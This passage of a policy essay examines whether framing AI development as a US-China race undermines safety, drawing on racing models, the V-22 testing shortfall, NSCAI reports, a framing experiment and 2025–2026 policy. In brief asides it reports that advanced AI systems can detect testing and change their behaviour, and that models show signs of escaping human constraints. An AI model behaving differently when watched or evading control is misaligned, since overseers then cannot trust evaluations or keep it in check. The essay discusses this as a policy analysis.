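In these models, a team always prefers its own success to a rival's. Katja Grace argued in TIME in 2023 that winning an AI race may not be worth the risk. In a classic arms race, a side could at least win by building faster. But if the likely winner is advanced AI itself, rushing can be the losing move even for a selfish player. She compared developers to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person sprints, reasoning that someone else might sprint too and would be clumsier.

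Grace argues that whether to hurry depends on several facts that the word "race" obscures. These include how much safety slower work would add, how far one developer's precautions protect everyone, whether coming second would be a small loss or a disaster, and how other developers would respond.

Armstrong and colleagues' model can represent part of her argument. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of only 0.1, a purely selfish laggard would let the leader win, because it would get 0.9 by doing so and less than 0.8 by overtaking.

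A simple calculation shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose that a country could be certain of winning if it rushed, and that its rival, if left to win, would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The country should rush only if its own chance of disaster stays below a limit that depends on enmity:

| Enmity | Highest chance of disaster at which rushing still pays |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% |
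| 0.5 | 55% |
| 1 | Just under 100% |

Grace's argument is therefore strong for people who could live with a rival's success but weak for those who consider it as bad as a catastrophe. Two officials could agree about the technology's dangers and still disagree about whether to hurry. The calculation leaves out misjudgment. Including it would probably strengthen Grace's argument, since a country that underestimates its own chance of disaster will rush when it should not.

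In the 2026 essay that compared AI developers to chess champions, Grace also imagined cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates, each trying to get one before its enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. The contents matter because people use the race to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss agreements as hopeless, and both arguments hold only if winning would be good for the winner.

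Her argument works better as advice than as a prediction. She acknowledged in TIME that researchers and investors who want fame and fortune may care a lot whether Meta beats Microsoft, even if it matters little to most people. They could have good selfish reasons to rush while the public bears most of the risk.

### Shortcuts in military testing

Scharre made a related claim about armed forces in Foreign Affairs in 2019. He warned that countries rushing to deploy unsafe AI in order to win would endanger themselves as much as their opponents. His claim is easier to accept than Grace's, but also narrower, because he had accidents with existing kinds of AI in mind. An unreliable targeting system could kill a country's own soldiers or start a fight that nobody wanted, but it could not take control of the country.

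The best-documented example in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Its developers planned 103 tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state. Under schedule pressure they ran only 33, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. In April 2000 the condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. Four crashes during development killed 30 people in all, and the Pentagon continued with the aircraft.

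The V-22 case shows that a military organisation with every reason to want a safe aircraft can still skip two-thirds of an important set of tests. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, which he said had mattered more than completing the tests. A race with China could add to such pressure, but the case does not show that a foreign rival caused the tests to be skipped. It is evidence about the effect of deadlines, and armed forces face many of those in peacetime too.

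Scharre largely accepts the objection that armed forces want weapons that work. Militaries often require sturdier equipment than civilians buy, even if it is bulkier or performs less well, and commanders want to keep control of their own forces. He thinks that without competitive pressure, militaries could probably make AI reasonably safe, though with some accidents.

But armed forces also accept accidents as part of their work. Between 2006 and 2020, accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 American service members. Slow procurement does not protect against accidents either, because an organisation can move slowly overall and still rush the stage that matters most for safety. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from first idea to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

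Even developers who want reliable AI may be unable to check that it is reliable. Scharre cites a 2019 independent assessment by RAND that found the Pentagon's testing "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI applications were safe and performed well. Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced AI systems can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour as a result. Running all 103 planned tests would have told engineers a good deal about the V-22, but equally thorough testing may therefore reveal less about an AI system.

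### Race talk without a race

Scharre's 2019 claim was about the perception of a race, which can do harm even if no race exists. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of Cambridge had already made this distinction in a paper dated 15 November 2017, less than three months after Putin's remark. The paper shared the best-paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society. They assessed the risks of the race narrative separately from those of an actual race. The dangers they considered included developers cutting corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for other ways to describe the rush to develop AI that would encourage collaboration.

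In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team chooses its safety level according to what it believes about the other team. If a speech convinces officials that a distant rival is close behind, or that the rival's success would be a catastrophe, they have a reason to cut precautions even though the rival has done nothing. Pointing to real competition is therefore not enough to defend race talk, and disproving the race would not by itself remove the danger.

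During the Cold War, the United States falsely believed that the Soviet Union was building missiles quickly. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when the Americans learned of their mistake, they had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The Americans went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. Khrushchev had hoped his boast would discourage the United States from competing, but it had the opposite effect.

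This is good evidence that talk can speed up a build-up, but weaker evidence about safety, because the case concerns the number of missiles and not how carefully engineers tested them. The case also shows that correcting a false belief may not end a race, since most of the American missiles came after the truth was known.

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some worry remained until the first test in 1945. Fear of a German bomb had helped start the Manhattan Project, and it was one reason the Americans pressed on. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he would have "done nothing for the bomb". Yet Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, note that unnecessary risks continued even after Germany's defeat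 had become clear.

### Whether a secure lead buys safety

The strongest case for racing on safety grounds is that a country far ahead can slow down without being overtaken. Aschenbrenner wrote that a "healthy lead" would allow the United States to "cash in" part of it when necessary and use the time to make superintelligence safe. Anthropic has made a similar argument for a lead of one to two years.

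The formula d/e, the lead divided by enmity, partly supports efforts to widen the lead. At full enmity (e = 1), increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety level from 0.2 to 0.5. But complete safety requires a lead as large as the enmity, and steps that increase the lead may also increase enmity. Suppose that export controls widen the lead from 0.2 to 0.3, while anger over them raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.9. The leader's safety level then falls from 0.4 to 0.33. Whether chip controls make AI safer therefore depends partly on how the rival reacts, which cannot be measured by counting chips.

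*Safety Not Guaranteed* also warns that a hostile and fairly capable rival may gamble because it is behind. A lead is safest when it is so large that the rival has no real chance, or when the rival does not much fear the leader's success. A lead of a few months over a capable and frightened rival meets neither condition.

The leader must also choose to use its lead to improve safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model it always does, because it knows exactly how dangerous its AI is and gains nothing from a larger margin of victory. Real developers don't know how dangerous their systems are or how far ahead they will be next year, and they can always use the extra time to extend their lead. Rendall and colleagues criticise Aschenbrenner for assuming that Washington would make safety an important goal once it was ahead.

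A country's lead may not give any one of its developers time to be careful, because they also compete with one another. If the best American laboratory is a year ahead of China but only a few weeks ahead of another American laboratory, the relevant lead is a few weeks. Export controls do nothing to widen it. Rules that apply to every company in the country could help more, since no company would fall behind its domestic competitors by obeying them. Rendall and colleagues note that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom, but that this is hard to do between sovereign states. Domestic regulation may therefore be the most direct way for a country that is already ahead to use its lead to improve safety.

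## Why race framing left little room for shared risks

In the models of racing teams, a disaster harms every team equally, whichever one causes it. American writers on the AI race paid much less attention to dangers of this kind than to the danger of losing. This may be partly because the race frame ranks countries, which leaves no natural place for a danger that is the same whoever leads. Shared risks such as accidents, unintended escalation and loss of control are nearly the same whoever leads.

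The claim is that the race frame makes shared risks easy to overlook, though people who use it can still worry about accidents. Suppose that the United States leads China in military AI, and that each country's systems have a 1 per cent chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. If new and more complicated systems raise both chances to 5 per cent, accidents become five times as likely in both countries, but the United States still leads. An official who asks only who is ahead would miss the increase in risk.

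Four mechanisms could produce this effect:

- Writers measure success by relative position, so a danger that leaves the ranking unchanged seems unimportant.
- Safety looks like a cost, or a handicap that the rival does not carry.
- Cooperation with the rival looks like a concession.
- Writers look for risk in the rival's AI and overlook it in their own country's.

### Success as relative position

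Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google's business in China, published *AI Superpowers* in 2018. He expected machines to be able to do 40 to 50 per cent of American jobs within about two decades. He thought the main threat from AI was "tremendous social disorder and political collapse" caused by unemployment and inequality, which could happen in the leading country as easily as in any other. But *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a review by Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding in Foreign Affairs that November, said that most of the attention went to his chapters on whether China would overtake the United States. The Economist's headline was "In the struggle for AI supremacy, China will prevail", although Lee warned in his final chapter against thinking of AI as an arms race.

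Zwetsloot and colleagues feared that Lee's exaggeration of China's strengths would make an already zero-sum conversation worse. In a zero-sum contest, one side's loss is always the other's gain, so the description, taken literally, rules out a disaster that harms both countries. The reviewers warned that a return to Cold War thinking could lead governments to deploy accident-prone weapons too early or to spread dangerous capabilities by mistake.

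That warning takes up one sentence of their essay. Although they distrusted the question of who was ahead, they gave most of their attention to disputing Lee's estimate, which a review of his book had to address. They pointed out, for example, that a $150 billion Chinese fund for the chip industry had invested only $12 billion since 2014, while Samsung had spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in 2017 alone.

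Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. Chaired by Eric Schmidt, with Robert Work as vice chair, it described success in similar terms. Its *Final Report Executive Summary* (2021) criticised the government for not organising or investing "to win the technology competition against a committed competitor". A country could win that competition and still suffer a serious accident with its own AI.

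### Safety as a handicap

Security writers seldom treated safety as a handicap in these years, since armed forces want weapons that work. The NSCAI commissioners even warned that competition could threaten safety by pushing states to field untested systems quickly and to prefer designs that react too fast for people to supervise.

The idea that safety is a handicap is much easier to find in debates about regulating companies. A company pays for its own precautions, while much of the benefit goes to other people. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, quotes the speech and describes a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. The ban's supporters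 argued that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. Congress did not enact the ban.

Vance objected only to "excessive" regulation, which almost nobody favours. Supporters of the ban went further and would have stopped states from adopting sensible rules as well as bad ones.

### Cooperation as a concession

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of NSCAI's 2021 report, opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. The commissioners expected any promises from Russia and China to be "empty ones", so they saw signing a treaty as a concession that would mainly restrain countries that obey international law.

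Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons also had reasons that did not depend on rivalry. Governments had discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. To check that a country was complying, foreign inspectors would need access to the code in its weapons at short notice, and few governments would allow that.

The frame's influence is clearer in the commissioners' advice on nuclear weapons. They wanted the United States to state publicly that only people may authorise a nuclear strike, and to seek the same pledge from Russia and China. If neither would agree, Washington should "mount a strong international pressure campaign" to condemn the refusal. The pledge would reduce a danger to everyone, but the commissioners also planned to use a refusal against the two rivals.

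### Risk in the rival's AI

The same chapter has the clearest example of writers attributing the danger to other countries. The commissioners judged that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure that American autonomous weapons were "safe and reliable", but saw little evidence that America's competitors had equally rigorous procedures.

The commissioners had some evidence about Russia and China. Russia had used poorly performing robotic ground vehicles in Syria, and a Chinese manufacturer was advertising an armed drone, the Blowfish A3, as capable of lethal strikes on its own. The commissioners also noted that neither country had published anything like the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires senior officials to approve such a weapon before development and again before use. But a government can have strict procedures and keep them secret, so the lack of published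 rules shows that Russia and China are less open and only suggests that they are less careful.

The favourable judgment on American procedures is harder to accept, because RAND's independent assessment in 2019 had found the Pentagon's testing "nowhere close" to ensuring that its AI was safe. The commissioners knew about this problem, since another chapter of their report recommended changes to how the Pentagon tests AI. They also argued that AI could make American strikes more accurate, citing a study which found that misidentifying targets caused about half of the incidents in which American forces harmed civilians in Afghanistan.

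### Security writers on common dangers

Several of the best-known security writers did discuss dangers common to all sides. In April 2018, Elsa Kania proposed in Defense One that the United States, China and Russia hold talks on the safety of military AI. She wrote that AI remained brittle and easy to hack or deceive, so its use could lead to accidents, miscalculation and "inadvertent escalation". She suggested common testing standards, and fail-safes or "circuit breakers" to keep people in control of robotic systems.

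Kania's model was the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States developed these locks during the Cold War and later shared the technology, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Kania proposed safety talks because she expected the competition to continue. She doubted that any major military power would accept a ban on autonomous weapons, which 26 states then supported, and thought compliance would be hard to verify.

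Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, went further a month later. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), he accepted that the American military had good reasons to seek technological superiority, but added that "superiority is not synonymous with security". His argument has four steps:

1. The main reason to seek superiority is that it deters attacks.
2. Deterrence works on people who intend harm. It does nothing to prevent accidents.
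3. New technology spreads soon after its invention, often to countries with lower safety standards and smaller safety budgets.
4. More countries then operate more complicated systems that interact with one another, so the pursuit of superiority increases the risk of losing control.

Danzig disputed the idea that success means being ahead. He also saw danger at home, predicting that the American national security establishment would sometimes "lose control of what it creates". In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), he said that "error is as important as malevolence". He thought keeping a person in the decision had little and declining benefit. He wanted Washington to work with its opponents on reporting systems, shared controls, contingency plans and treaties, because an AI system or a pathogen that another country released by accident "could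 become as much our problem as theirs".

Imbrie and Kania argued for cooperation in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (2019), a CSET brief. They worried that countries would rush to deploy unsafe or untested systems, that attackers would corrupt the data behind them, and that opposing sides' AI systems would interact in unexpected ways. They also saw a difficulty with cooperation, since American researchers who help make China's military AI more reliable reduce the risk of an accident but may also help China deploy it sooner.

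A nuclear lock makes a bomb safer without making it more powerful. The NSCAI commissioners doubted that anyone had found a comparable safeguard for AI, one that prevents accidental escalation without making the weapon much better at fighting. So there can be a sound military reason to see cooperation as a concession. How much weight that reason deserves depends on whether rivals would hold back unreliable weapons, a question Imbrie and Kania left for later research. If Beijing would deploy them anyway, helping to make them safer reduces the danger to both sides.

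In January 2020 CSET's *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI* proposed adding AI safety to the existing American talks with China and Russia on nuclear and cyber matters. A year later the NSCAI commissioners, despite their low opinion of Russian and Chinese promises, recommended several joint measures:

- an agreement on how autonomous military systems should behave near one another, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea
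- "automated escalation tripwires", which would stop AI from escalating a conflict in certain situations unless a person stepped in
- regular talks with Russia and China on how AI affects crises
- research on features that stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming autonomous weapons, which the United States might share with both rivals

The commissioners defended a joint pledge not to automate nuclear launches, even though nobody could verify compliance. They reasoned that countries would have less incentive to automate launches if they trusted one another not to. They called this a prisoner's dilemma, but it fits the stag hunt better, because each country would do best to cooperate if it trusted the others to cooperate. The commissioners were therefore more hopeful about cooperation than their term suggests.

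Writers who thought in terms of competition did write about shared risks, but they covered only part of the range. Kania's article deals with brittle systems, accidents and escalation and does not mention general AI. Danzig used the phrase "loss of control" in his subtitle, but he meant accidents, sabotage and unexpected effects when complex systems interact. The NSCAI chapter covers the risks of weapons malfunctioning, escalating a conflict or reaching terrorists. None of the three treated developers losing control of a generally capable AI as a main concern.

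### How far the AI of the time explains the gap

The simplest explanation for why shared risks got little attention is that AGI did not exist. In 2018 the Pentagon's best-known AI project picked out objects in drone video, and analysts who wanted to prevent the next accident had good reason to study that kind of software. Scharre expressed a common view in Foreign Affairs (2019) when he dismissed fears of a robot uprising and wrote, "The real threat will come from humans." *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by Marine Corps University, states that several years before its publication, few people even in Silicon Valley took the security threat from AGI seriously.

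The idea was nevertheless available. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had appeared in 2014, and Allen and Chan's Belfer study of July 2017 listed mitigating catastrophic risk among its three goals. But a security analyst who followed expert opinion would have seen the danger as serious and several decades away. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. On average, the researchers put the probability of an extremely bad outcome, possibly including human extinction, at 9 per cent.

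Later race writing can help distinguish the two explanations. Writers who used the race frame should have kept ignoring loss of control as AI improved if the frame alone had kept it out, but should have begun to mention it if the reason was the state of AI at the time.

In 2017 Eric Schmidt predicted that by 2030 the Chinese would "dominate the industries of AI", and in 2021 his commission wrote about winning the competition with China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warned that "a race for AI-enabled dominance endangers all states", partly because one state might lose control of its AI. The paper still built its strategy on great-power rivalry, and proposed a form of deterrence in which states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid for dominance. Dan Hendrycks had long worked on AI safety and may account for some of the change from Schmidt's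 earlier position.

Other institutions also turned their attention to shared risks. In 2025 Perry World House and RAND asked security experts to write about how a race to AGI could make the world less stable. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reported that by November of that year, provisions on loss of control had appeared in a California law, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

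The state of AI at the time therefore probably explains most of the silence about loss of control between 2017 and 2021. It does not explain why the commissioners trusted American testing more than the evidence justified, because the weapons being tested were already in development. It also does not explain how governments rank the danger of losing control now that they know about it.

### An experiment on race messages

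If race talk crowds out concern for shared risks, it should do so among ordinary readers too. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested this in June 2018 on a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was beginning. One of four randomly assigned groups read nothing more, and each of the other three read a further message.

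People then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

| Further message | People | Agree with investing | Disagree with investing | Agree with cooperating |
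|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 510 | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| Nationalist: America must stay ahead, with a leaked memo about China's "21st Century Manhattan Project" | 505 | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| War risks: racing could cause catastrophic accidents, with a quotation from Elon Musk | 493 | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| Common humanity: the same warning about accidents, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking | 492 | 50% | 13% | 51% |

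Only the warning about war had a statistically clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. The change was small in absolute terms. The average score fell from about 0.61 to 0.45 on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). The share of people who agreed fell by three percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by six.

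Even this effect is uncertain. The common-humanity message opened with the same warning about accidents and had almost no effect. Zhang and Dafoe also compared three messages on each of two statements, and six independent comparisons at the usual significance threshold have roughly a one-in-four chance of producing at least one false positive.

The experiment also cannot measure the effect of the race frame, because everyone read about an arms race first. Among people who read nothing else, equal shares supported military investment and cooperation, and their answers to the two statements were almost unrelated. Americans who had just read about an arms race did not generally see cooperation as the opposite of competing, even when told that it would mean their country giving something up. When Zhang and Dafoe asked where the two countries might cooperate, people thought cooperation was most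 likely on making AI safe and aligned with human values, putting the chance at 48 per cent on average.

More recent polls suggest a similar mixture. In July 2026 Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43 per cent of Americans considered it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in developing AI. Three months earlier the polling firm Change Research had asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules and keeping the American lead, and a majority chose stricter rules (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, 2026). These results are compatible, since a person can want the country to lead but want safety more. If the race frame has drawn attention away from shared risks, it has done so more among officials than among the public.

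### Official texts of 2025 and 2026

President Trump's second administration spoke of AI in terms of rank from the start. One of his first executive orders declared the need to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. The administration's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025 under the title "Winning the AI Race", opens with a line about a race for global dominance. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticised the government for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner.

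The plan fits the first mechanism well, since its title and opening define success as position relative to rivals, but the other three less so. It proposed research into how to interpret and control AI systems, and tests of advanced American models for dangers such as help with cyber attacks or biological weapons. Part of the stated reason was that armed forces find it hard to use AI whose behaviour they cannot predict. The administration thus included safety work by presenting it as a way to compete. That argument supports research that makes AI more useful, but it gives no reason to accept a precaution that only slows development.

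In a 2026 memo on military AI, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Department of War, ranked moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its developers and users intend. This is the clearest official example of safety treated as a handicap, because Hegseth acknowledged the danger and still put speed first. His comparison resembles the British railway memorandum of 1903 that Jervis criticised, because it weighs American haste against American delay and leaves out the case in which the United States and its rival both take more care.

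In early November 2026, according to Reuters, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. This position is looser than Hegseth's because it lets the country give up some of its lead for safety, but it makes the acceptable amount of safety depend on what China does. A rule that both countries adopted would easily meet Trump's condition, since it need not change the gap between them, so the condition is an argument for talks with Beijing.

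Such talks have produced limited results. American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a pledge close to the one the NSCAI commissioners had wanted. In July 2026 Trump confirmed that AI would be on the agenda of his planned September summit with Xi, according to Seth and Quaggin's *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* in the South China Morning Post.

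Both governments have been willing to discuss AI while competing over it. Beijing may also have more to discuss than it did in 2018, since an essay in the Communist Party journal Qiushi warned in November 2026 that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. But neither the Geneva meeting nor the nuclear statement limited how quickly anyone could develop AI. The nuclear statement was relatively easy to make because neither side had to give up anything it wanted, and an agreement to slow down would be much harder to reach.

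### Whether race talk blocks regulation

Abiri considers race talk a direct obstacle to domestic safety rules. He uses "Regulation Sacrifice" to mean the belief that each month gained in the race adds more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He accepts that countries are competing, unlike many critics, but asks whether deregulation would make a country safer. He thinks supporters of deregulation make three false promises.

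The first promise is a lasting lead. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months, so a government that drops a safeguard gives up something permanent for a brief advantage. This is a good argument that deregulation won't produce a long lead. But someone who expects even a short lead to be decisive once AI improves itself quickly will see a narrow gap as a reason to hurry.

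The second promise is faster innovation. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. Much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. That is reason to doubt claims that any rule would be ruinous, but having to test a model for several months before release could cost an AI company more than a pollution limit costs a factory.

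His case is most convincing on the third promise, greater security. He expects cyber attacks and AI-generated disinformation in the near term, then the spread of biological weapons, and eventually AGI that its developers cannot control. An American model could cause any of these harms inside the United States. A lead of a few months over the best Chinese model would not make a terrorist who used an American one to design a pathogen any less dangerous.

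Some critics of the arms-race frame would answer that a country can compete and cooperate at the same time. Pascal and Hwang recommended a "mix of competition and cooperation" in 2019, and an essay in Fortune (2026) rejected zero-sum thinking about AI. The nuclear locks and the agreement on incidents at sea show that enemies can cooperate on safety without ending their rivalry. This is a good reply to the claim that competition rules out talks, but it only partly answers Abiri, who is concerned mainly with domestic rules. Those rules need no agreement from Beijing, but opponents can still use race talk to defeat them in Congress.

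The legislative record gives him some support. Despite race talk, California required developers to assess and reduce the risk of loss of control, and the House's ten-year ban on state rules failed. But the binding American law that Stix and colleagues cite came from a state, while the federal proposal they cite was still a bill. State legislators answer to voters more for local safety than for the country's position against China, so they have less reason to see a safety rule as helping a rival.
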